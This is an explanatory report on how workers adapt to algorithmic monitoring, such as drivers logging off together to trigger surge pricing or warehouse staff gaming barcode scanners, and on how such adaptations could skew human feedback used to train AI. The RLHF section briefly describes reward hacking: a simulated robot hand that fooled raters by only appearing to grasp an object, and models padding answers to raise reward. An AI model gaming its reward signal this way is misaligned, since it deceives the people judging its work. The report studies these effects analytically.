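# How workers adapt to algorithmic monitoring, and what that implies for human feedback used to train AI

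## What does monitoring software record, and how does AI learn from people's behaviour?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Most research on it concerns ride-hailing and food delivery, where a driver may never deal with a human boss, but similar software now runs in warehouses, call centres, shops and offices. Workers learn what the software counts, and some change what they do. Companies that build AI also collect records of human behaviour, which they use to train their models. They pay people to compare a model's answers, they can draw on their users' clicks and ratings, and at least one has recorded its own staff at their keyboards. The people whose behaviour trains AI may also adapt, and the model would then learn from behaviour that differs from what its builders think they collected.

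*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) defines algorithmic management as the use of software to do tasks that human managers used to do. The software need not involve AI. Rolf's *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* gives a simple example, a rule that counts an employee's sick days and schedules a review meeting once the total passes a threshold. The OECD's policy brief on the Milanez survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, lists fifteen uses. Some instruct workers (setting a schedule, assigning a client), some monitor them (tracking work speed, location or the tone of a phone call), and some evaluate them (setting a target, keeping a leaderboard).

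### From an action to a consequence

Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, met patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes, reviewed their blood work and adjusted their medicines, often with an interpreter. Her employer tracked how long her calls and appointments took, and questioned in performance evaluations why she needed so long with each patient, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026).

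The action here is a conversation with a patient. An employer cannot easily observe the quality of that conversation, so it relies on a signal, a recorded trace of behaviour that stands in for what it cannot observe. In Duong's case, the signal was minutes. Minutes become a score when someone compares them with a norm, and the consequence was pressure to spend less time with patients. This process loses a lot of information. For example, an interpreter makes an appointment longer and presumably safer, but a record of minutes does not distinguish that extra time from dawdling.

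People took the last step at Duong's clinic, as they usually do in conventional firms. Rolf describes the software in those firms as mostly working behind the scenes and making recommendations to managers. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms leave nearly every step to software.

### How common monitoring is

Milanez and her co-authors surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and found that 90% of US firms used at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. According to a note in the OECD brief, these figures are high partly because the definition is broad, since a firm counts if it uses any one of fifteen tools. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites narrower US figures from the same survey, with 72% of firms monitoring the speed of work and 55%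 monitoring the content of workers' communications.

Workers report less monitoring. A survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2024 and 2025 drew 70,316 responses, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 37% of EU workers have their working hours monitored automatically, 36% are monitored with track cards and 14% with cameras. Software sets schedules for 24% and assigns tasks to 21%. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a 2024 U.S. survey in which 69% of workers reported some electronic monitoring and 37% said their productivity was monitored. In a larger survey in early 2025, about 42% of employees said their employers or clients used technology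 to monitor their performance at least a little, and another 17% were not sure.

These figures can all be correct, because managers report on the whole firm, while workers report on their own jobs and often do not know what software is running in the background. Online platform workers report the most monitoring. In a survey by the EU agency Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, three-quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

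Firms are also more likely to record workers' behaviour than to score it. In the four European countries in the OECD survey, 67% of firms have monitoring tools, but only 35% have tools that evaluate workers. The difference matters because workers have little reason to falsify log-in times that nobody checks.

### One log, two uses

An employer can use records of a worker's behaviour to judge the worker or to train a system, perhaps one that does the same work. Cullen and colleagues point to call centres, which have long recorded conversations "for quality assurance" and now use the recordings to train customer-service AI. Some office software records an employee clicking through applications and copying data between forms, then builds a bot that repeats the routine.

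The call-centre case is more instructive because performance measures used to manage agents also become training labels for the AI. Transcripts are often labelled with details such as the length of the call and whether the agent was a recognised top performer, so that the model can learn what the best agents do. If an agent lowers her average call time by getting rid of difficult customers, that average misleads her manager, and the AI also gets a misleading example of how to handle such customers.

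Meta tried to keep AI training separate from employee monitoring. In April 2026 it told employees about a tool that would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Its models still had trouble with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted by Paul and Horwitz (2026). A spokesman told Paul and Horwitz that Meta would not use the data for performance assessments or any purpose other than training. But ordinary monitoring software also collects keystrokes to check on people, so only the company's promise separated the two uses, and employees had to decide how far to trust it.

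More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the recordings would include passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that the resulting AI would replace them. Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. It has not said whether it used the data to train any model. The petition is evidence that people object to such recording, but not that they changed how they typed. Cullen and her co-authors ran an experiment on whether workers hold back when they know that the record will train an AI. The large surveys of monitoring do not ask whether employers reuse monitoring records to train AI, so the number that do is unknown.

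### How a model learns from comparisons

In the call centre and at Meta, people show how to do something and the model imitates them. A model can also learn from people's judgments of what it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a second model, which is trained to predict human judgments. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps, which developers repeat.

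1. A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to the same prompt. A rater, a person whom the company pays to compare, score, correct or write AI outputs, picks the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model to many such picks. This is usually a language model with a small addition, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty typically keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

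In the third step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, so any oddities in the raters' choices carry over into the scores. User feedback (ordinary users' ratings, clicks, edits and continued use) can also supply the judgments in the first step, if a developer trains on it.

RLHF is now only one part of this late stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a good reply, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human preferences are now used largely for style and qualities that are hard to quantify, where there is, almost by definition, no answer key to check the raters against.

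The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. The developer fits the scores by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the choices that raters made. For a single pair, if a share $p$ of raters prefers A, the fitted gap $r_A-r_B$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If A is short, B is long, and 75% of careful raters prefer A, the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 in favour of the short answer.

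If raters toss a coin for one comparison in ten, the share for A becomes 0.9 × 75% + 5% = 72.5%. If they instead always pick the longer answer in those comparisons, the share becomes 0.9 × 75% = 67.5%. The table adds two closer pairs.

| Careful raters who prefer the short answer | Gap, all careful | Gap, 10% random | Gap, 10% for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
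| 54% | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

Coin-tossing shrinks the gap but never reverses it, since 0.9$p$ + 0.05 is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The developer can compensate by buying about 23% more comparisons, which gives the same confidence in a close call. The tilt towards length is worse because it reverses every pair in which more than 50% but less than about 55.6% of careful raters favour the short answer. For those pairs, more data of the same kind only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. In the last row, two equally good answers score 0.20 apart because one is longer. When the third step trains the model against these scores, padding an answer is an easy way to raise the reward.

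The arithmetic assumes many votes on one pair, which a real reward model seldom gets. A real model learns which features go with winning across thousands of different pairs, so a preference for length in some comparisons can raise the scores of long answers everywhere. The arithmetic understates that problem. It also overstates the danger from biases that developers know about, such as one towards length, because they can correct for them. Biases that nobody has thought to look for are more worrying.

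Careless answers are not always random. Casper and colleagues note that raters paid per example have an incentive to cut corners and that mistakes can be correlated across raters. If tired raters all choose the longer answer, or the first one, their carelessness biases the feedback in that direction. Casper and colleagues also describe the standard formal model, in which a rater's feedback depends on the rater's own desires, the example and random noise, and they add that it is wrong in several ways. Among other things, it leaves out what the rater thinks will happen to the answer.

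### Four ways to adapt

A help desk, for example, might use software to count the tickets each agent closes, and use the notes on those tickets to train a chatbot.

*Gaming* means changing a signal without making the change in the work that it is meant to show, as when a support agent marks a ticket as closed while the customer's printer still jams. *Task selection* means choosing tasks that raise a score without more skill or effort. For example, an agent may take the password resets and leave the corrupted databases to colleagues, even though she properly resolves every ticket she closes. *Withholding* means keeping knowledge, effort or data out of the record because of how somebody may use it. An agent who knows which cable causes a common fault might talk the customer through the fix by phone and write only "resolved" in the notes, so that the chatbot doesn't learn it.

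*Misreporting* means stating a false preference to influence the result. Suppose the company asks its agents which of two draft replies by the chatbot helps the customer more. A fourth agent thinks the second draft helps more but picks the first, which passes the customer on to a human, because he wants the chatbot to do this often.

An agent who closes a ticket because she sincerely believes the printer works, when it doesn't, also creates a false record, but she has made an honest mistake that she would have made even if nobody were counting. An agent who finds a faster way to fix printers closes more tickets because she has got better at the job, which is presumably what the employer wanted when it started counting. The employer can't tell from the count alone whether an agent has improved, gamed the measure or chosen easy tickets. It needs another measurement that agents had no reason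 to manipulate, such as how many customers call back within a week.

The distinctions are not always clear. If Duong had cut every appointment to ten minutes, her log would have recorded her time accurately, but it might have been worthless as a measure of efficient care. Whether she would have been gaming it depends on what the log was meant to measure.

The four adaptations all push in the same direction. People who face the same count have the same reason to push it the same way, so their adaptations are more likely to add up to a bias than honest errors, which partly cancel out if people make them independently. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

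The law can apply at two points in RLHF. The better known is the model being trained. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images, and training produced a hand that moved between the viewer and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. The raters were judging as honestly as they could. The law can also apply one step earlier, to the raters and users, who can form their own view of what the system collects from them and how it will use it. This raises the question of what a system learns from people who know what it collects.

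## How do gig drivers change what dispatch and pricing systems see?

Ride-hailing and delivery companies monitor their drivers mostly through a phone app, which records whether it is on, where the phone is, and which offers the driver accepts, declines or cancels. Passengers add a rating after the trip. Dispatch software uses these signals to choose who gets the next job, and pricing software uses them to estimate whether drivers are scarce. Drivers control most of these signals. A driver can switch off the app while parked and ready to work, and the phone doesn't have to be in the car.

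### How drivers learn the rules

Companies publish little about how dispatch and pricing work, so drivers guess, test their guesses and compare notes. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) lists guessing first among the ways Uber drivers respond to the software that manages them, before resisting it, switching to other apps and gaming it. Much of the guessing happens on forums, where drivers tell stories about what the system is doing and other drivers echo them. Möhlmann and Zalmanson describe the result as "an urge to act" in their own summary, which appears in Solman's *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing* (2017).

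*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives examples of gig workers sharing what they learn about pay. Uber drivers use a group chat to tell each other whether an area the app advertises as high-paying really is. Chinese couriers trade tips about temporary subsidies on WeChat. Two drivers for DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, noticed that an order seemed to pay slightly more, perhaps 25 cents, each time somebody turned it down, and they built a campaign on this.

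Drivers can change the data a company collects even if they are wrong about how the company uses it. For *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, Cameron and Rahman studied a large ride-hailing company and a freelancing platform over several years, and one of them drove for the ride-hailing company. Some drivers who expected a bad rating from a passenger gave the passenger a bad rating first. They believed the company would compare the two ratings and discount both, although they had no inside knowledge of how it used ratings. This left complaints on record about passengers who may have done nothing wrong. A model trained on those ratings to spot difficult passengers would learn to flag people who are merely hard to please.

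### Logging off together

Uber and its American rival Lyft add a surge charge to the fare when passengers outnumber available drivers. The charge is supposed to bring out more drivers and persuade some passengers to wait, but it also gives drivers a reason to make it look as if few of them are available.

In August 2017 the University of Warwick reported that Uber drivers were deliberately logging off to trigger surge pricing. Mareike Möhlmann, Lior Zalmanson and Ola Henfridsson had interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts from the drivers' forum UberPeople.net. In one thread a driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew because this happened every week.

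Uber replied that many of the drivers' comments were untrue and that the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible", according to Bridge, in *Not fare*. Sekani Wright, a Los Angeles driver, criticised the study more harshly in his column *Your Private Driver*. Drivers had long talked about such plans, he wrote, but he had seen no sign that one had ever succeeded. He had never seen more than a few dozen drivers willing to commit, in a city with thousands on the road. By his account, more than half of Uber's drivers worked under 15 hours a week and wouldn't want to spend that time parked with the app off. If some did log off, he argued, others would take their passengers. If the fare rose anyway, some passengers would wait for it to fall, and the surge would collapse as soon as the absent drivers came back.

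Wright had a point about the evidence. A forum post calling for a log-off shows only that a driver wanted one, and a boast that it happens every week doesn't prove that it does. Better evidence came in 2019 from a car park at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a report by the local television station WJLA, described 120 to 150 waiting drivers who switched off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night. One driver said on camera that they knew when the planes landed and logged off five minutes before. Youn's *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (2019) recounts that they all logged back on after the surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

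Uber repeated its denial, and Lyft threatened to remove drivers who logged off together. Zalmanson told Youn that his team had found "some incidents" in 2016 and 2017 and that only Uber could detect the pattern with near certainty. He and his colleagues later interviewed Uber executives and engineers too, for *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021), but that study was also qualitative, so it can't establish how often drivers log off together. The practice exists in at least one place, but no one outside the companies knows how common it is elsewhere.

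Suppose an engineer uses the airport's logs to train a model that predicts how many drivers a higher fare attracts. Night after night, the logs show drivers disappearing, the fare going up, and a hundred drivers appearing a minute later. The drivers are in the car park the whole time, and the prospect of surge pricing causes the shortage. But the model would learn that Reagan National is short of drivers in the evening and that surge pricing fixes the shortage almost at once.

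### A game for two drivers

Why would this work at an airport and fail across Los Angeles? Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, boil the problem down to two drivers. Let $D$ be the average number of passengers, somewhere between one and two, and $S$ the number of drivers online. When $S$ is at least $D$, passengers pay the base fare. Otherwise

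$$\text{fare} = \text{base fare} + \text{maximum surge} \times \frac{D-S}{D}$$

A driver who has logged off can log back on and take a passenger at the higher fare before the software lowers it again, but risks losing the first passenger to a driver who stayed online.

In an example with two drivers, the base fare is $10, the maximum surge is $10 and demand averages 1.5 passengers. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each has a 75% chance of a passenger, so each expects $7.50. If one logs off, the fare rises to $13.33. The driver who stayed online is sure of a passenger at that price, while the other has a 50% chance of finding a second passenger on returning and so expects $6.67. If both log off, the fare doubles to $20 and each expects $15.

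| Demand | Both online | Only driver offline | Only driver online | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $15.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 |
| 1.5, but 3% of passengers give up per extra dollar | $7.50 | $4.67 | $13.33 | $10.50 |

In the first row, each driver wants to do whatever the other does. Both would be better off logging off together, but a driver who logs off alone loses 83 cents. This coordination problem is fairly mild, because logging off is the better bet for any driver who thinks the other is more than one-third likely to join in. In the second row, each driver is better off logging off whatever the other does, so they don't need to coordinate. With these fares, that holds for any demand above about 1.58.

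The last row includes Wright's patient passengers. At a fare of $20, demand drops from 1.5 to 1.05. Each driver now earns more by staying online, whatever the other does, even though both would still earn more by logging off together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so any driver who joins a log-off is tempted to defect.

So the sceptic and the television station could both be right. The airport drivers sit in one car park, can watch each other's screens, and serve passengers who have just landed with luggage. A part-time driver in Los Angeles can't see what thousands of rivals are doing and has good reason to expect them to stay online. Schröder and colleagues also simulate 160 drivers at a single location and get repeated evening surges like those at Reagan National. But the simulated drivers follow a strategy that maximises their joint earnings, so the simulation leaves out the difficulty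 Wright described.

### Looking for log-offs in the prices

Schröder and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, requesting a new estimate every 2 to 30 seconds. They separated the slow price changes that come with traffic from the sudden jumps of a surge.

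At Reagan National, evening price surges had no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving planes, which suggests that passengers weren't causing them. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had similarly large and frequent surges. Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surges, and San Francisco had strong but infrequent ones.

The team concede that this does not prove that drivers in those cities caused the surges, though they think it likely. The surges could also have arisen without any strategy on the drivers' part. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites earlier theoretical work in which the supply of drivers rises and falls in cycles simply because the pricing rule switches between a high price and a low one. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need to know where the drivers were while their apps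 were off, which the price data don't include.

### Log-offs that cost drivers money

Yu and colleagues show that drivers may keep logging off even where it doesn't pay. In their model, drivers keep arriving in an area such as a city centre, and the company gradually adjusts the price, counting only the drivers who are online. All the drivers log off when the price falls to a lower limit and return when it climbs to an upper one.

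In one of their examples, the price moves between a lower limit of 0.3 and an upper limit of 0.9, where 1 is the most any passenger would pay. It takes six units of time to climb while all the drivers are offline and another six to fall back while they work. No driver gains by departing from this pattern alone. A driver who logs on before the others has to cover the whole area and make long trips to collect passengers, and one who logs off before them has to wait too long for the next peak.

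Yet the drivers end up earning less. The first few get 0.9, but the price then falls, and most passengers travel when it is low, so the average trip pays about 0.53. If everyone had stayed online and the price had settled at its most efficient level, every trip would have paid 0.8, with less waiting. Yu and colleagues prove that in sufficiently dense markets, every stable cycle of this kind lowers drivers' total earnings compared with that efficient steady price.

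This doesn't contradict the two-driver game, in which drivers who don't log off get only the base fare. A real company's prices may also be well below the efficient level, in which case drivers could still gain by logging off. But the result means we can't assume that a distortion will go away by itself because it hurts the people who cause it. Engineers who look for distortions in a log by asking who benefits could miss this one.

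Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price, set roughly where demand would be twice its level in the efficient state. In the example, that minimum is 0.6, which would stop the price from falling to 0.3.

### Declining cheap orders

DoorDash drivers can raise their pay without logging off. In 2019 Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos started #DeclineNow, a campaign that asked drivers to refuse every order under $7. If they were right about the software, it offers each refused order to another driver for slightly more money. The raise then generally goes to that other driver, who may never refuse orders.

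Sigg and colleagues spent time in the campaign's Facebook groups and then built a model of the campaign. In the model, one order arrives each minute and keeps a driver busy for half an hour, so 30 drivers are just enough. Each order is offered to a random idle driver, starting at $4. Each refusal raises the offer by 25 cents, so an order reaches $7 after 12 refusals.

When there are more than 30 drivers, free-riding is a serious problem. If half the idle drivers belong to the campaign, the chance that 12 members in a row decline an order and a thirteenth accepts it is about 1 in 8,000. Even if 90% belong, only a quarter of orders reach $7. The 10% who don't belong take the rest at an average of about $5.14, and they get the extra $1.14 because members who are still waiting for work turned those orders down.

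With fewer than 30 drivers, the free-riding disappears. No other driver is idle, so a driver who refuses an order is offered it again at higher prices, up to $7. A six-mile delivery costs about $3.60 in fuel and wear. After these costs, a driver who holds out for $7 earns $6.80 an hour, compared with 80 cents for one who accepts every order.

Gig work usually has too many workers, which makes the campaign harder. Sigg and colleagues cite a large Asian city with 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. They suggest that members work in shifts, so that fewer of them compete at once. They also prove that, in a model where the company never stops raising its offer and customers never cancel their orders, the campaign always raises average pay across all drivers, including non-members.

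A model that treats every refusal as a sign that the job isn't worth the money to that driver would overestimate what drivers need to be paid. Some refusals do honestly reflect low pay, such as when a driver turns down $3 for a trip that costs $3.60. Nearly a third of DoorDash orders lost drivers money after basic expenses, according to a 2020 report by the advocacy group Working Washington that Sigg and colleagues cite. But a driver who refuses $6.50, and would have happily taken it before joining the campaign, is misreporting what pay they would accept, and the log records both cases as refusals. Without information about the campaign, the model might also attribute the refusals to the restaurant or the neighbourhood.

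### Phones in trees and other tactics

#DeclineNow is one of 30 cases of collective action that Sigg and colleagues gathered from forums, news reports and academic papers. In eight of them people only pool information, in 21 they act together on the system, and truck drivers who resist electronic logging devices do both. The catalogue is good evidence of variety and no evidence of frequency. Many entries concern music fans or social-media users rather than workers, and the authors describe one, a tool against facial recognition, as only theoretical so far.

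The best-known entry involves Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. Some hung phones in trees near a pick-up point and synced them with the phones they carried, so that the software would register them as closest and offer them the job. The table lists this with other tactics from the catalogue and from Cameron and Rahman, who take some of theirs from earlier studies.

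| Tactic | Entry in the log | Likely false lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a phone in a tree near the pick-up point | A driver waiting next door | Drivers who are close by take a long time to arrive |
| Call an unwanted passenger and talk them into cancelling | A cancellation by the passenger | Passengers on that route often change their minds |
| Cancel a ride just before the destination, so that an annoyed passenger can't rate it | A cancelled ride with no rating | Few passengers are annoyed |
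| Get friends and family to request rides | A high acceptance rate | The driver is willing to take most jobs |
| Park where nobody orders rides, to collect guaranteed hourly pay | An available driver | The area has plenty of drivers and little demand |
| Place fake orders with a restaurant's help to reach a bonus | Completed deliveries | The restaurant is popular |
| Split one freelance project into several contracts | Several five-star ratings | Several separate jobs went well |
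| Have customers tip 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash | A tiny tip | The customer was unhappy with the service |

Some of these entries are false, such as the location of the phone in the tree. Others are harder to catch because they are true. When a driver calls a passenger with a sob story to avoid a short trip from the airport without losing his place in the queue, the log records the passenger's cancellation but not the reason for it. Ending rides early distorts the data by leaving ratings out. If drivers cut short the rides that are going badly, the remaining ratings come from rides that went well, and collecting more of them won't correct the average.

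Drivers also switch off the app to avoid work they don't want (task selection). Georgetown University's *Tax Uber and Lift the Veil* describes a study of 40 Uber drivers, many of whom said they avoided poorer, Black neighbourhoods around Washington and turned off the app after dropping somebody off there. In the log, those drivers look as if they have finished work. A model given only the locations of online drivers might underestimate demand in these neighbourhoods because few drivers are online there. If the company then sent drivers elsewhere, it would unintentionally make the avoidance worse.

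### When drivers are just getting better

Some drivers depart from the software's advice without trying to manipulate the system. Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Learning on the Go*, analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 workers completed for a retail delivery company in New York City over 364 days. The workers shop for the goods and deliver them. They choose orders from a list in which the software marks some as recommended, and they are free to ignore the recommendations.

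New workers relied heavily on the recommendations but followed them less as they gained experience. They also became more efficient and delivered on time more often. Workers preferred stores they already knew, and the top performers had the strongest preference. This looks like ordinary learning, since a worker who knows where a store keeps its products has information that the recommendation software lacks.

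A company that treats these departures as disobedience would penalise some of its best workers. Training the recommender on acceptances alone would be a less obvious mistake. Beginners accept the most recommendations, partly from inexperience, so the software would get its most positive feedback from the people least able to judge it.

The study doesn't test whether the company's recommendations were bad for experienced workers or merely didn't suit their tastes. It also provides little evidence about Uber, where drivers get one offer at a time and can't browse. But it offers much more evidence than any of the interview studies, and most of the adaptation it documents is the kind an employer would want.

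### How platforms respond

Researchers usually hear about these tactics from drivers, but *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms between them. The managers described a game of cat and mouse. They often discovered a tactic by luck, a week or two late, when an odd pattern turned up in the data, and then had to guess what couriers were doing to produce it.

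Their guesses could be wrong. One manager with years of experience said that if couriers walked out without notice, people in the company might conclude that "probably the competitor is paying a lot of money". A model would make the same mistake from the same data.

Once managers understood a tactic, they could often make it harder to use. When couriers repeatedly rejected orders to push up the fee, one platform capped the fee at £45 and told the customer after 15 minutes that no rider was available. Some couriers marked food as delivered and kept it, so the same platform introduced a two-digit code that the customer gives at the door, which cut these cases to about a tenth of their previous number. Platforms used facial recognition against shared or duplicate accounts. They also updated the app and checked whether the phone was on Wi-Fi or a mobile network to catch couriers who faked their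 location.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit a loophole end up helping the company close it, and that the new controls then apply to everyone, including couriers who never cheated. The managers may well have exaggerated their success, and they could only describe tactics they had noticed. Some fixes may also backfire. Schröder and colleagues warn that capping surge charges is an ineffective response to log-offs and can even encourage them if passengers are very sensitive to price.

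The measures that seem to work best check a physical fact, such as whether the customer has the food, which a two-digit code can confirm. Only the courier knows why they turned down a £6 order, so no code can establish the reason.

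## How do warehouse workers change their productivity records?

Some workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses where the company stores goods and packs orders, have learned to scan barcodes without moving the goods. They can do this because a scan proves only that somebody scanned that barcode at that moment. Warehouse records still look harder to manipulate than those of a dispatch app, because a courier can turn down an order for reasons that nobody else knows, while a warehouse worker has to scan a barcode that is normally on the object the company wants to move.

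### How scans become a score

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe the system from the workers' side. Every item, shelf, container and workstation has a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. Workers scan the badge to log in. After that, stowers, who put goods on shelves, scan each item and the shelf it goes on. Pickers, who fetch goods for orders, scan a container, a shelf and an item. Each scan carries a time and a worker's identity, which is enough for the software to calculate several measures:

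- *Scan to scan* is the time between one scan and the next.
- *Units per hour*, which workers call their rate, is the number of items they get through in an hour.
- *Takt time* is the average time a stower takes to scan and stow an item.
- *Time off task* is the total length of the gaps in a worker's activity that are long enough to count.

According to workers' posts online, a new picker has to handle more than 200 items an hour, and the figure rises to 420 in peak season, or one item every 8.6 seconds. Short breaks count against the rate, so workers speed up afterwards to make up the lost time. One worker said that managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperforming unless they accepted the worker's excuse.

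Workers gain nothing by going well past their targets. The US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions interviewed 135 Amazon workers for an investigation published in 2024. It found that workers got no benefit from meeting their quotas, but faced discipline and could lose their jobs if they missed them. One worker described shoving goods through the conveyor system "even if it isn't supposed to go there". Amazon called the committee's interim report misleading.

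Time off task has its own penalties. In 2019, managers at a New York warehouse had to question the worker with the most idle time on each shift, according to the AI Incident Database. Their instructions, Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines*, counted any gap of five minutes or more. A total of 30 minutes brought a written warning, and two hours in a day brought dismissal. If a worker's gaps add up to 80 minutes, the manager subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each of two paid breaks, which leaves 34, enough for a warning. If the worker says that a conveyor jammed for ten of those minutes and the manager believes her, the total falls to 24 and she gets no warning.

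Clark, an Amazon executive, later played down the measure's role in discipline, telling staff in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* (2021) that it was mainly for finding problems with their tools and only secondarily for finding underperformers. Clark said Amazon would now average it over a longer period to get "more signal and less noise". Averaging makes one bad afternoon less likely to get a worker disciplined, but the scanner record still looks the same whether the worker has wandered off or is waiting for a mechanic.

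Some tasks, such as restocking stations, clearing away empty containers or teaching a new colleague, leave no scans, so a worker or manager has to enter a code for them by hand. One worker who trained others said that, to the computer, she was "doing nothing" until she typed in her task.

### Tricks with the scanner

Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon workers for two years and interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states. The workers called their methods "tricks". Several of the descriptions come from a single person, and people who discuss their job online may know more tricks than their colleagues. Cheon had no access to the warehouses or their logs, so the study can't show how many workers use these tricks or how often.

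One picker said the most common tricks were ways to keep up a worker's rate. When the software assigns a route with items spread far apart, some pickers log out of the scanner and wait five minutes. The software gives the route to somebody else, and when they log back in they probably get a better one. This is task selection, much like drivers switching off the app to avoid certain neighbourhoods. The picker walks less and her units per hour go up, but a colleague walks the long route instead, and the warehouse just loses five minutes of work. Software that compared the two pickers would rate the first as faster, and if it set everyone's pace by her, people on long routes would have to match a speed reached on short ones.

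*Virtual picking* requires a cart with a laptop and a printer. The picker prints copies of the shelf and item barcodes, then scans them without walking to the shelf. A worker who did this said it let her boost her pick rate "really high". Presumably she still had to fetch the goods, but she could choose the order instead of going back and forth as the computer directed, which may have saved her some real work. But the log shows her scanning at one shelf and, seconds later, at another that might be across the building. Software that estimated walking times from her scans would make them far too short and set a pace that was impossible on foot. The stock records would also be wrong until she collected the goods.

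The same worker chose easy items first. Handling many chocolate bars raised her rate early on, which gave her more time for heavy items such as popcorn machines. If she gets to the popcorn machines before her shift ends, her total for the day is accurate, because she has done the same work in a different order. Her hourly figures are still misleading. A system that ignored the weight of the items might classify her as someone who tires quickly, or who could keep up her chocolate-bar pace all day if she tried. If she leaves the popcorn machines for the next shift, she also makes her colleagues look slow.

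Other tricks hide time away from the workstation. A stower taking a break would ask a friend nearby to come over after two or three minutes, pick up his scanner and stow one item. The friend does real work, but the log records it under the stower's name and shows his one long absence as two short pauses. If Amazon used such logs to set the time allowed for toilet breaks, it would allow too little, and workers without a friend at the next station would suffer most.

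This stower believed that the system raised "red flags" after two or three minutes. The New York guidelines started counting at five minutes, and Clark wrote of absences that typically lasted more than half an hour. Warehouses may use different settings, but the two friends may also have been hurrying unnecessarily. Even if they were, they would still have changed the data, as did the drivers who gave bad ratings first.

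Workers also use smaller tricks that exploit how the software defines a pause. Pickers told each other that the time since their last scan stopped counting if they left a menu on the screen, so some opened it before going to the toilet. The software measures a break from the last scan before it to the first scan after it, so a worker can gain a few seconds by getting two items ready, scanning one as the break begins and scanning the other immediately on returning.

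### Ten identical books

One stower was proud of a trick for identical items. The normal procedure is to scan a book, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf, and repeat this for each copy. When he has ten copies, he scans the same book and the shelf ten times in a row, then shelves all ten together.

Suppose each scan takes 2 seconds, shelving one book takes 6, and shelving a pile of ten takes 20. These invented times show which part of the improvement is real.

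| | One book at a time | Ten scanned, then shelved together |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Shelving | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| True time per book | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Recorded time per book, if the software ignores the pause after the last scan | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| True books per hour | 360 | 600 |
| Books per hour implied by the record | 360 | 900 |

The recorded time falls by 6 seconds a book. He really saves 4 of those seconds, because he reaches into the shelf once instead of ten times. The other 2 only seem to be saved, because he does the shelving after the last scan. If the software adds the shelving time to the next item, that item looks very slow, but the average is correct. If it treats the shelving time as a gap between jobs, the average is too low. A manager who divided the day's books by the day's hours would get the correct rate either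 way.

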